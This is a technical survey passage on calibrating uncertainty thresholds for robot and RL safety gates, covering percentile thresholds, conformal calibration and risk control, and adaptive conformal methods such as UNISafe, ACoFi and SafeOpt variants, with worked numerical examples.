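| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No threshold | 3,656 | 2,810 |

The best of these thresholds was the largest disagreement in the data, which is the 100th percentile. The 90th percentile, which suited the Atari student, would have been tighter, so a percentile that works for one purpose may not work for another. With looser thresholds, the learned simulator overestimated the return, and Kidambi and colleagues recommend tightening the threshold when this happens. An agent exploring a real machine would have to discover the overestimate through real failures.

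### How often the agent stops and how often it does harm

The main objection to percentile thresholds is that they fix how often the agent stops, however dangerous the task is. Suppose a gate at the 90th percentile stops the agent 1,000 times in 10,000 steps. The table compares a task with 10 dangerous steps to one with 3,000, both for a score that ranks every dangerous step above every safe one and for a random score.

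| | 10 dangerous steps | 3,000 dangerous steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect score** | 0 misses, 990 false alarms | 2,000 misses, 0 false alarms |
| **Random score** | 9 misses, 999 false alarms | 2,700 misses, 700 false alarms |

Even a perfect score leads to 990 needless stops in the first task and 2,000 misses in the second. The alarm rate is 10% in all four cases, so it doesn't show whether the gate works. Similarly, when İlhan and colleagues used the same percentile in every game, the share of wrongly imitated actions ranged from 6.5% in Freeway to 27.6% in Enduro.

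The consequences also differ greatly between the two tasks. Assume that each dangerous step leads to an accident unless the gate closes, and that an accident is 100 times as bad as a request for help. In the first task, the 1,000 requests are as bad as the 10 accidents they prevent, so the gate has no net benefit. In the second, the gate misses 2,000 accidents, which are as bad as 200,000 requests, and 2,000 more requests would have prevented them all.

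Hoque and colleagues' work suggests a reason to use a percentile. A person can handle only so many requests, especially when supervising several robots, and sending more will not produce more answers. If the supervisor can handle 1,000 requests, they are best spent on the 1,000 most dangerous steps, and a percentile threshold selects those steps if the uncertainty score ranks danger well. Hoque and colleagues also point out that if people decide when to step in instead, they have to watch every robot all the time.

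This reply justifies using a percentile to limit a person's workload, but it does not make the remaining steps safe. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that fewer interventions may save money, but withholding help that a robot needs can undermine safety. In the task with 3,000 dangerous steps, the supervisor's limited time is a reason to stop or slow the robot, not to let it take the other 2,000 alone. Where standing still is harmless, a designer can halt the robot at a fixed level of risk and use the percentile only to decide which halted robots a person should help first.

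The objection is weaker if the percentile comes only from steps known to be safe. If τ is the 90th percentile of those scores, the gate stops about 10% of safe steps, and the number of dangerous steps it stops can rise with the number that occur. If every dangerous step scored higher than every safe one, the gate would stop all 3,000 dangerous steps and about 700 of the 7,000 safe ones. Setting τ at the 5th percentile of scores from dangerous steps instead limits misses to about 5% of those steps. This requires recorded failures, as hand tuning does, and with only 50 of them the 5th percentile depends on the two or three lowest scores. The next section explains how to allow for such small samples.

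## Choosing the threshold from a declared error rate

In conformal calibration, people state an error rate they can tolerate, such as 5% false alarms, and a program computes the threshold from recorded cases. An operator can usually judge whether one needless stop in twenty safe actions is acceptable, but not whether 0.5 is a good limit for a variance. The calculation is close to that of a percentile threshold, with a small correction for the number of recorded cases that lets people prove the gate's average error rate.

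### Split conformal calibration

The usual version has four steps:

1. Train the model that produces the uncertainty scores, then leave it unchanged.
2. Collect n new cases of one kind, such as safe actions, and compute their scores.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Set τ to the score ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number and α is the declared error rate.

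*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines split conformal prediction by the requirement that the scoring rule not depend on the calibration data. With 99 safe actions and α = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so τ is the 95th smallest score. With 50 actions, the rank is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so τ is the 49th smallest score. An ordinary 95th percentile would be the 48th.

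The proof requires the scores to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. When a new safe action joins the 99 recorded ones, its score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is above τ only if it is among the five highest, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. This result doesn't depend on the score's unit, the shape of its distribution or how well it measures danger.

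With only 18 recorded actions, the formula selects the 19th score, which doesn't exist. Even the highest recorded score would be too low a threshold, because the new action has a 1 in 19 chance (5.3%) of scoring above it, which is more than the declared 5%. The program then sets τ to infinity, and the gate never closes. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) states that the threshold is finite only if α is at least 1/(n + 1). An error rate of 5% therefore requires at least 19 recorded actions, 1% requires 99, and 0.1% requires 999.

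The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a designer might have collected, but the designer has only one. With 99 cases, the true false-alarm rate of the resulting threshold is between about 1.7% and 10% for 95% of calibration sets. With 999 cases, the range narrows to between about 3.7% and 6.4%.

Exchangeability can also fail. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold during the run when conditions drift, and conformal policy control handles agents whose own learning changes the data. Later sections cover both.

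### Which error the calibration limits

Calibrating on safe actions limits false alarms but not misses. To limit misses, the designer needs scores from n unsafe actions and sets τ to the score ranked ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ from the bottom. With 50 recorded failures, as in Shithil and Liu's sweep, and α = 0.05, this is the second-lowest score. A new unsafe action scores below it with a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. With 50 failures, this method cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/51, or about 2%.

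*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) calibrates warning systems for drivers and for a grasping robot in this way. In the driving case, a simulator predicts where nearby cars will go, and the system warns the driver if the predicted distance to another car is too small. The calibration data are situations in which the cars actually came too close. If the simulator predicts badly, the system raises more false alarms, but its guaranteed miss rate stays the same.

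By the usual statistical standard, 30 recorded dangerous situations are too few to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, because a system that misses 5% of dangers still has a 21% chance of catching all 30. Conformal calibration can meet the 5% target with the same 30 situations, but its guarantee is weaker because it covers only the average miss rate across calibration sets. It sets the threshold at the least alarming of the 30 situations, and the next dangerous situation has a 1/31 (3.2%) chance of looking even less alarming. In 21% of calibration sets, the resulting threshold has a true miss rate above 5%, which is offset by lower rates in the other sets.

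The guarantee also applies to each new situation separately, so several misses can occur together. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but matters more to a company with a large fleet. They report that misses were not highly correlated in two real driving datasets.

Recorded failures are hard to collect, so it helps to use each one fully. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a quadcopter warning system built from only 25 unsafe trajectories. Its nearest-neighbour method uses all 25 both to build the score and to calibrate it, which allows a miss rate as low as 1/26, or 3.8%. A random forest, a standard machine-learning classifier, needed 10 of the 25 set aside for calibration, so its lowest possible miss rate was 1/11, or 9.1%. In 20 repetitions, calibrating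 on safe and unsafe trajectories together led to fewer false alarms than calibrating on either kind alone.

A designer may want to limit both false alarms and misses. If keeping false alarms to 5% requires a τ of at least 0.4, and keeping misses to 5% requires a τ of at most 0.6, any value from 0.4 to 0.6 meets both limits. If the first limit instead requires at least 0.6 and the second at most 0.4, no threshold meets both, and the designer has to relax one of them or find a better uncertainty score.

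The number of accidents depends on both the declared miss rate, α, and how many dangerous actions the agent proposes. With a 5% miss rate, an agent that proposes 3,000 dangerous actions will carry out 150 of them on average, and one that proposes 10 will carry out 0.5 on average. People who declare α therefore need some idea of how often the agent will propose something dangerous.

### When some errors are worse than others

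Split conformal calibration counts every error as equally bad. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the count with a loss, a number that measures how bad the outcome is. A control parameter λ sets how cautious the system is, and the loss must never increase as λ increases. The program chooses the smallest λ for which

> n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R(λ) is the average loss over the n calibration cases and B is the largest possible loss. The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. For a gate, more caution means a lower τ, so the program looks for the highest τ that meets the condition.

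This invented example has nine recorded attempts. The loss is the share of an attempt's dangerous steps that the gate would let through, so B is 1. The declared limit is α = 0.2.

| τ | Sum of the nine losses | Average loss | Left side of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The program chooses 0.3. At 0.4 the average loss is below 0.2, but the condition adds a tenth case with the worst possible loss, which raises the average to 0.24. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the condition becomes (errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With 99 cases and α = 0.05, this allows four errors, which gives the 95th score again.

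The proof compares the program with a hypothetical designer who also knows the tenth loss. The designer would never choose a more cautious setting than the program does, because the program uses the largest possible value for the tenth loss. At the designer's setting, the average of all ten losses is at most α, so by exchangeability the expected loss of the tenth case is also at most α. The program's setting is at least as cautious, so the expected loss at that setting can't be higher.

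Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a program that marks polyps in medical images to keep the average share of polyp pixels it misses at or below 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, this share had a mean of 9.87% and a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The mean met the target, but many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

The last step of the proof fails if more caution can increase the loss. A gate has this problem whenever its fallback is dangerous, such as stopping a car on a motorway. Lowering τ then prevents some accidents and causes others. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if more caution can increase the loss, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the user declared.

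They fix this by replacing each case's loss at a given threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. For example, if halting a car in one recorded case has a loss of 0.6 at τ = 0.1, that case's loss counts as at least 0.6 at every higher threshold. This restores the guarantee, but if halting is dangerous in many cases, there may be no threshold that satisfies the condition.

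A milder version applies the correction to the average loss rather than to each case. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) points out that this is less pessimistic but guarantees the limit only as the number of calibration cases approaches infinity. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two parts. First, a loss that falls with caution makes the choice of setting stable, meaning that knowing the new case in advance would not have led to a lower loss on average. Second, this stability controls the loss, so other ways of making the choice stable can also provide a guarantee.

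### UNISafe

UNISafe, a system by Seo and colleagues, uses a conformal threshold to keep a robot away from situations that its world model, or learned simulator, hasn't learned to predict. A separate ensemble of five to ten networks learns to make the same predictions as the world model, and the uncertainty score is how much these networks disagree with each other.

The steps of one trajectory depend on each other, so they are not exchangeable. Seo and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole trajectories held out from training. They take a high percentile of the uncertainty scores in each trajectory, then apply the conformal rule to these values. For a robot that plays Jenga, they used 30 trajectories, the 90th percentile and a conformal coverage level of 90%, which makes the threshold the 28th lowest of the 30 values. At least 90% of new trajectories like the recorded ones should then have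 at least 90% of their steps below the threshold. The average share of steps above it can still be as high as 19%, because it may be exceeded by every step in the remaining 10% of trajectories and by a tenth of the steps in the others.

If the threshold were set from each trajectory's highest score instead, 90% of trajectories would have no flagged steps. The researchers found this threshold too lax, because a single noisy score can determine a trajectory's maximum.

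UNISafe then treats unfamiliar states as failures. It gives each state a safety margin,

> margin = min{predicted safety, κ(τ − u)}

where κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if a classifier recognises a failure or if the uncertainty score u is above τ. The program next works out, inside the world model, the lowest margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If the proposed action would bring this value too close to zero, a fallback policy takes over. The gate can therefore close several steps before the robot reaches an unfamiliar state, while it can still turn back. Seo and colleagues also describe a version that halts the robot if even the fallback's action is too uncertain.

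They first tested the system on a simulated car, for which they could calculate exactly which states are safe. The training data were 1,000 safe trajectories that never entered the forbidden region. The table shows the results of raising and lowering the calibrated threshold by 0.3.

| Threshold | Safe states judged unsafe | Unsafe states judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 15% | 3% |
| Calibrated | 7% | 5% |
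| 0.3 higher | 1% | 56% |

Loosening the threshold was far more harmful than tightening it. The shift is in the units of the score, so it isn't comparable with the 20% shift that Shithil and Liu tested. The 7% in the table is consistent with the declared rate of 5%, because the guarantee covers uncertainty scores on trajectories like the recorded ones, while the table shows how the whole system classifies states from everywhere on the map.

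In another test, the car had to avoid an obstacle in the middle, and the data included 50 random trajectories, some of which hit it. From 181 difficult starting positions, the car stayed safe 82% of the time with UNISafe and 63% with a filter that recognised only known failures. Over all safe starting positions, the simpler filter did slightly better, at 98% against 97%. With 500 or more random trajectories in the data, the two filters classified states equally well. The uncertainty threshold was therefore useful mainly when the data contained few failures.

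The next task was to pull the middle block out of a simulated stack without dropping the top one. Each row of the table covers 1,000 attempts.

| | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Filter for known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with ensemble variance as the score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

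Seo and colleagues credit UNISafe with the lowest failure rate, but the version with ensemble variance failed slightly less often. It did so by leaving more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished, so the main version better balances avoiding failures with completing attempts.

The declared error rate was again 5%, yet a fifth of the attempts failed and the filter overrode more than a third of the actions. The guarantee does not cover the overrides that respond to known dangers rather than uncertainty. It also does not cover the trajectories that follow an override, which may not resemble the recorded ones. The researchers describe the guarantee as an assurance about one component, not about the safety of the whole system, and add that a prediction can be wrong even where the ensemble agrees.

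On the real Jenga robot, researchers replayed the actions of 50 attempts in which the tower had collapsed. It collapsed again in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter for known failures, even though that filter had a more cautious safety margin. This is strong evidence that UNISafe can prevent such accidents. However, all 50 attempts were failures, so the test can't measure how often UNISafe interrupts good attempts, which is the error that the calibration limits. With only 30 calibration trajectories, the share of good attempts with too many flagged steps could plausibly be between 2% and 22%.

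### Certifying a whole policy

Conformal calibration can also determine whether a trained policy may run at all. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) applies it to controllers for papermaking and a standard simulated chemical plant. The system approves a policy, rejects it or abstains, rather than gating single actions. If it abstains, a conventional controller keeps running the process.

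For each policy, the system searches a simulator for the noise, delays and drift at which the policy begins to fail. A neural network turns the results into a predicted risk p. For calibration, the researchers trained about 500 other policies and labelled each one unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of fresh scenarios. A safe policy gets a score of 0, and an unsafe one gets 1 − p, which is large if the network wrongly considered it safe. With α = 0.10, the conformal rule takes the 451st lowest score, q, and the system approves a new policy if

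> p + q ≤ 0.05

In practice, q tends to either have no effect or block every approval. If fewer than 50 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe, q is 0 and the calibration adds no safety margin to the network's prediction. If 50 or more are unsafe and have a predicted risk below 0.95, q is above 0.05 and the system can't approve anything.

Under the theorem, at most 10% of all policies can be both unsafe and approved. If fewer than 10% of policies are unsafe to begin with, approving every policy would satisfy this limit. If the system approves only a fifth of all policies, half of those could be unsafe without exceeding it. The main experimental result instead measures the share of approved policies that fail, which was 4.4% for DEPLOY-RL and 8.6% for the best alternative. This is a good result, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

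All the evidence comes from simulators. When operating conditions differed from the declared ones by 30%, the failure rate rose to 19.4%, and regular recalibration brought it down to 9.2%. The guarantee also requires the new policy to be exchangeable with the calibration policies, which came from 18 training configurations with different random seeds. Jang and colleagues note that selecting policies can break this condition, so it may not hold for a policy an engineer picked because it looked best.

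Labelling also takes 250,000 simulated runs, with 500 scenarios per policy. An exploring agent changes its policy constantly, so this kind of certificate is better suited to the end of training than to deciding what the agent may do during training.

### Pooled and separate environments

A declared error rate can hold overall and still fail in each environment. Suppose two environments are equally common, and safe actions always score between 0 and 1 in the first and between 10 and 20 in the second. A designer who pools the calibration data and declares a 10% false alarm rate gets a threshold above 90% of all the scores. Because this threshold is above every score from the first environment and 80% of those from the second, the gate never stops a safe action in the first but stops one in five in the second.

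A difference in reward scale alone can easily produce uncertainty scores that don't overlap between two environments. If rewards are ten times larger in the second environment and nothing else differs, the variance of its value estimates is a hundred times larger. Neither a percentile threshold nor a conformal threshold corrects for mixing scores from these two scales.

Pooling calibration data across environments can be more dangerous when the data are unsafe actions. If the declared miss rate is 10%, all the misses may come from the environment with the lower scores. In that case, if that environment supplies half of the unsafe actions, the gate misses 20% of the unsafe actions there. If it supplies only a tenth, the gate may miss all of them while the overall miss rate is still 10%.

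More data won't remove this problem, because the guarantee covers only the average over all cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee the declared rate for every possible input without assumptions about the data. However, a method can guarantee the rate for each of a limited number of categories. Luo and colleagues describe Mondrian conformal prediction, a variant that sorts the cases into categories and calibrates each one separately. They treat unsafe situations as one category, and a designer can likewise treat each environment as a category.

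If the scores in the example are spread evenly, separate thresholds for each environment would be near 0.9 and 19, and each would lead to about 10% false alarms. The program has to identify which environment it is in, and each environment needs its own calibration data. At a declared rate of 5%, ten environments need at least 190 cases in total instead of 19. If the declared rate limits misses, all of these cases must be recorded failures.

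The minimum of 19 cases also gives unreliable thresholds. A threshold calibrated on 19 cases for a 5% error rate has a true error rate above 10% about one time in seven. If ten environments each have their own threshold, the chance that at least one exceeds 10% is 77%. With 99 cases per environment, or 990 in total, that chance is still 23%.

Rescaling the scores before pooling them needs less data. A designer could divide the scores in each environment by their median, which can be roughly estimated from a few cases, and calibrate a single threshold on the results. This removes differences that are purely of scale, but the guarantee again covers only the average over environments. If unsafe cases are available from every environment, the designer can also use the lowest of the separate thresholds everywhere. This keeps the limit on misses in each environment but causes more false alarms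 in most of them. Neither method provides a guarantee for an environment the agent has never entered, because it has no calibration cases yet.

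## Adjusting the threshold while the agent runs

A threshold calibrated before exploration suits the policy, model and surroundings at that time, but all three can change. As the policy learns, it takes the agent into new states. Retraining changes the scale of the uncertainty scores. When someone leaves objects on the workbench or rearranges the cables, a fixed threshold misses more unsafe actions, as it did on the USB arm. Supporters of continual adjustment conclude that no threshold stays right for long, so the program should keep correcting it based on the errors it observes.

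### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès introduced the best-known correction rule in 2021, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It modifies split conformal calibration, which takes one fixed quantile of the recorded scores, by changing which quantile it takes after every step.

Suppose the USB arm predicts its next position and the program draws a margin around the prediction. The score is the distance between the predicted and the actual position. If the score is larger than the margin, the step counts as an error and err(t) is 1. Otherwise err(t) is 0. The program then computes

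> α(t+1) = α(t) + η · (α − err(t))

where α is the declared error rate, α(t) is a working rate that changes from step to step, and η is the step size, which Gibbs and Candès call γ. The next margin is the quantile of past scores at the level 1 − α(t+1). A gate can use this margin by allowing a movement only if the predicted position is further than the margin from anything the arm must not touch. A wider margin then has the same effect as a tighter uncertainty threshold.

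In the table below, α and α(1) are both 0.05, and η is 0.01. Past scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 mm, so the margin is 1 − α(t) mm. The example ignores the small effect of adding each new score to the record.

| Step | α(t) | Margin (mm) | Score (mm) | err(t) | α(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.9500 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.0505 |
| 2 | 0.0505 | 0.9495 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.0410 |
| 3 | 0.0410 | 0.9590 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.0315 |
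| 4 | 0.0315 | 0.9685 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0320 |

An error lowers the working rate α(t) by 0.0095, and a step without an error raises it by 0.0005. Nineteen error-free steps therefore cancel one error, which matches the declared rate of one in twenty. If the first six steps are all errors, α(t) falls to −0.007. The program then makes the margin infinite, which closes the gate and makes another error impossible. α(t) rises above zero again after 15 steps.

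After T steps, the average error rate satisfies

> |average error rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + η) / (ηT)

With the same settings, the allowed deviation is 0.96 after 100 steps, 0.096 after 1,000 and 0.0096 after 10,000, so the bound is almost uninformative at 100 steps. It doesn't require exchangeable data or any other assumption about how the scores are generated, so it still holds when the policy or the environment changes.

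The proof sums all the updates, which shows that the number of errors minus αT equals (α(1) − α(T+1))/η. The value of α(t) can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because the margin becomes infinite below 0, which prevents errors, and empty above 1, which forces them. This also shows that most of the 0.096 covers the harmless case of too few errors. Because α(t) never falls below −0.0095, the number of errors can exceed αT by at most (0.05 + 0.0095)/0.01, or 5.95. In 1,000 steps there can be at most 55 errors, a rate of 5.5%.

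The designer still has to choose the step size η. With η = 0.001, the excess could reach 50 errors instead of 5. With η = 0.05, it could reach only 1, but two errors in a row would close the gate completely for 19 steps.

### Learned safety filters with an adaptive switching level

A learned safety filter, such as UNISafe, estimates the lowest safety margin a robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can, and uses this safety value to decide when a fallback should take over. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) introduce ACoFi, a method that adjusts the switching threshold based on how wrong recent estimates have been.

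One step after each action, the program recalculates the action's safety value from the state that followed. The score is the amount by which the earlier estimate was too high, or zero if it was too low. Adaptive conformal inference turns these scores into a margin q, and the agent may follow its task policy only if the estimated safety value of the proposed action is at least

> q + γε + (1 − γ)l

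where γ is the discount factor, ε is a small fixed safety level and l is the distance to the nearest obstacle. With γ = 0.98, ε = 0.1 and l = 2, the switching level is 0.138 when recent estimates have been accurate and q is 0. If q rises to 0.5, the level rises to 0.638.

Huriot and colleagues tested this on a simulated car whose task policy steers towards a goal and ignores the obstacles. They also varied its speed and steering at random, which they had not done in training. The table shows averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each. A violation is a step on which the learned safety value is 0.1 or less.

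| Conditions | Violations, no filter | Violations, fixed level | Violations, adaptive level | Fallback steps, fixed level | Fallback steps, adaptive level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Steering varies | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Speed varies | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Both vary | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

The car always reached its goal. But the adaptive filter used the fallback more often in every row, so a stricter fixed level might have prevented some of the same violations. A harder driving task gives better evidence, because the two filters used the fallback about equally often there. Over 1,000 steps, the fixed filter had 140 violations and 435 fallback steps, and the adaptive filter with α = 0.2 had 36 violations and 424 fallback steps. The cars reached 1.16 and 1.20 goals on average, respectively. Without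 a filter, the car reached 5.92 goals but had 287 violations.

The declared rate, α, predicted the frequency of violations poorly. In the harder task, violations occurred on 5.4% of steps with α = 0.5 and on 2.0% with α = 0.1, so α served more as a way to adjust the agent's caution. Both the guarantee and these counts refer to the learned safety value, which can be wrong, rather than to collisions. Huriot and colleagues describe the result as a soft guarantee.

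### An error radius from what the robot observes

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show how this kind of check can miss a wrong safety value. They trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. The earlier and recalculated estimates agreed because both came from training inside the same inaccurate world model. UNISafe's ensemble disagreement also stayed low, because all its networks made the same mistake. With either filter, the car hit an obstacle.

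Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's error directly. The model summarises camera images as a list of numbers, called a latent state. At every step, the score is the distance between the latent state the program predicted and the one it infers from the new image. Adaptive conformal inference turns past scores into a radius. The program then searches all latent states within this radius of the next prediction for the lowest safety value, which the gate uses.

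Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.4, the fallback takes over at 0.15, and the safety value falls by 0.3 per unit of distance in the worst direction. The lowest value within a radius of 0.5 is 0.25, so the robot may continue. Within a radius of 1, it is 0.10, so the fallback takes over. In the slippery zone, the observed error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the fallback steered the car away in time.

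The radius has a calibrated maximum because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to anything physically possible. The program computes this maximum before deployment from whole recorded trajectories, as UNISafe does with its threshold. But the maximum removes the infinite margin that enforces the long-run bound, so Cao and Bansal prove a weaker bound that adds the share of steps on which errors may exceed the maximum. Unlike the original, the weaker bound requires the new trajectory to be exchangeable with the recorded ones.

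At the settings used for the real robot, the weaker bound allows errors outside the radius on 45% of steps plus 17 more steps. Over ten seconds of movement at 15 steps per second, that is 56% of steps, and even this limit holds with a probability of only 75%. This guarantee is too loose to establish much about safety, so the evidence for the method has to come from its experiments.

The real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful attempts with each of four filters under each of three conditions, 480 runs in all. Under familiar conditions, every filter rescued many of the failed attempts. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the adaptive radius rescued many, but ACoFi and a filter without adaptation rescued few. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the adaptive radius rescued twice as many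 as the next-best filter. Searching for the worst state raised the computing time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, still within the 67 available.

In simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The researchers gave the world model a mismatched time step or delayed images. Under these conditions, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, because it treats every unfamiliar state as unsafe. The adaptive radius completed the most attempts and had far fewer failures than ACoFi. It left more attempts unfinished than under normal conditions, partly because the task policy's training did not cover resuming after an interruption.

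### Shielding when the dynamics change between episodes

Friction, mass or gravity may change in ways the agent cannot measure. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) drew new values for such properties, between 0.3 and 1.7 times the normal ones, at the start of each simulated episode. Their prediction model is a weighted sum of functions learned beforehand. Refitting the weights to recent movements adapts the model to the new conditions without retraining.

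The shield, a gate that can choose among several actions, is active only when the robot is close to an obstacle. It samples several actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each. It then subtracts twice the conformal margin from the predicted clearance, because the predicted positions of both the robot and the obstacle may be wrong. If the clearance is 0.3 and the margin is 0.1, the result is 0.1 and the action is acceptable. If the margin is 0.2, the result is −0.1 and the shield rejects the action. The shield picks at random among the best acceptable actions or, if there are none, takes the action with the highest result.

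The declared error rate was 2%. A theorem limits the long-run share of unsafe steps to 0.02 + 0.98e, where e is the share of steps on which the shield finds no acceptable action. The limit is 2% if the shield always finds one and 11.8% if it finds none on a tenth of steps. Adaptation can widen the margin when predictions get worse, but a wider margin leaves fewer acceptable actions, so e may rise.

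Kwon and colleagues report that their full method, which also trains the policy to avoid high-cost actions, balanced reward and safety better than six other algorithms. Their detailed results are more mixed. They compared the full method with the algorithm it builds on across eight tasks and four settings for the number of sampled actions. The older algorithm was given the true hidden values. The full method had fewer unsafe steps in 19 of the 32 comparisons. With 50 sampled actions, it did better on seven of the eight tasks, but with 20 it did better on only two. Each result is an average of three training runs, and the differences are often smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison also tests the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the adaptive margin contributes.

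### SafeOpt with online conformal prediction

SafeOpt needs a bound on the norm of an unknown function to calculate its confidence multiplier β, and a wrong bound removes its safety guarantee. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, let β depend on how many unsafe inputs the algorithm has already tried. The designer declares a tolerable share α of unsafe trials, which must be above zero. The program keeps a running balance Δ and updates it after each trial:

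> Δ(t+1) = Δ(t) + η · (err(t) − α′)

err(t) is 1 if the trial was unsafe, and α′ is a target slightly below α. The multiplier β is the number of standard deviations that encloses a share Δ of a normal distribution. If Δ is 0.95, β is 1.96. If Δ is 1 or more, β is infinite, and the algorithm may try only inputs that the designer knew to be safe at the start.

With 50 trials, α = 0.3, η = 2 and an initial balance of 0, α′ is 0.276. If the first trial is unsafe, Δ rises to 1.45, so the second trial must use a known safe input. That safe trial lowers Δ to 0.90, and β becomes 1.6. If the third and fourth trials are also safe, β falls to 0.45 and then to 0. At β = 0, the algorithm accepts any input with a predicted value above the safety limit, however uncertain the prediction is.

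Known safe inputs cannot cause an error, so Δ has an upper limit, which the researchers use to prove that the share of unsafe trials is at most α. The proof makes no assumption about the function, but it needs exact measurements of safety. If measurements are noisy, the program counts a trial as unsafe unless it clears the safety limit by an extra margin. For 25 trials with normal noise, this margin is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise to give 90% confidence that the share of unsafe trials is at most α.

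In a simulation with the wrong kernel and α = 0.3, more than 30% of SafeOpt's trials were unsafe for a long stretch of the run. The adaptive version stayed within the limit throughout and found an input with 97.5% of the best possible performance, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in film recommendation, where a rating below 4 out of 5 counts as unsafe, and in a simulated chemical reactor. In the reactor, however, SafeOpt also met the limit when the noise was large.

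With the correct kernel and a valid norm bound, SafeOpt tried no unsafe inputs in 20 trials and reached about 83% of the best performance. The adaptive version, which was allowed two unsafe trials, reached 84.5%. Tolerating errors therefore improved performance only slightly when the theory's assumptions held. The main benefit is that the designer no longer has to trust those assumptions. Ten bad film recommendations in a hundred may be acceptable, but few robot owners would accept crashes at that rate.

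### Adjusting a limit on predicted cost

*Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents D-ATACOM, a method that adjusts a threshold based on the harm the agent has actually done. The threshold, δ, limits predicted cost rather than uncertainty itself. The agent learns a distribution of the total future cost of safety violations, and the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 10%, must stay below δ. For a normal distribution, the average of the worst 10% is the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations. A larger spread therefore makes the agent more cautious, but an unfamiliar action can still pass if its predicted cost is low enough.

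A threshold of zero would be impractical, because the network's predicted mean is always above zero and the agent could hardly explore. Günster and colleagues instead ask the designer for a cost budget. After each episode, the program moves δ towards

> predicted cost − (actual cost − budget)

Suppose the budget is 4 and the predicted cost is 6. If the actual cost is also 6, δ moves towards 4, the budget. If the actual cost is 7, δ moves towards 3. If the actual cost is 3, the prediction was too high, and δ moves towards 7. The rule therefore corrects for cost estimates that are consistently too high or too low. It also lets a person set a budget, which is easier to choose than a limit on a network's output.

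The program also stores past violations in a separate memory. Otherwise, as the agent became safer, new safe experience would replace the failures in the training data and the cost estimates would become too low. Günster and colleagues report safer behaviour during training than other methods and similar or better final performance, although the agent learned more slowly on tasks where the best policy stays within the safety limits anyway. Because δ changes only between episodes, an agent that starts causing damage can continue until the episode ends.

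### Average error rates and irreversible harm

The main objection to all these methods is that a correct long-run average can include a disastrous stretch. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.01, 1,000 steps without an error raise the working rate to 0.55, so the margin covers only the lowest 45% of past scores. If conditions suddenly get worse, 58 errors in a row can follow before the margin becomes infinite, yet the error rate over all 1,058 steps is still only 5.5%. In the USB arm's 120 steps per attempt, the rule permits up to 11 errors, and the first six can come in a row at the start.

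This matters little if an error only leaves a scratch that someone can polish out. But if the first error destroys the robot, no later steps can bring the average down. No positive declared rate can rule out errors entirely, because the rule loosens the margin until errors occur. Only setting both α and the starting value to 0 would rule them out, but then the margin stays infinite and the gate never opens.

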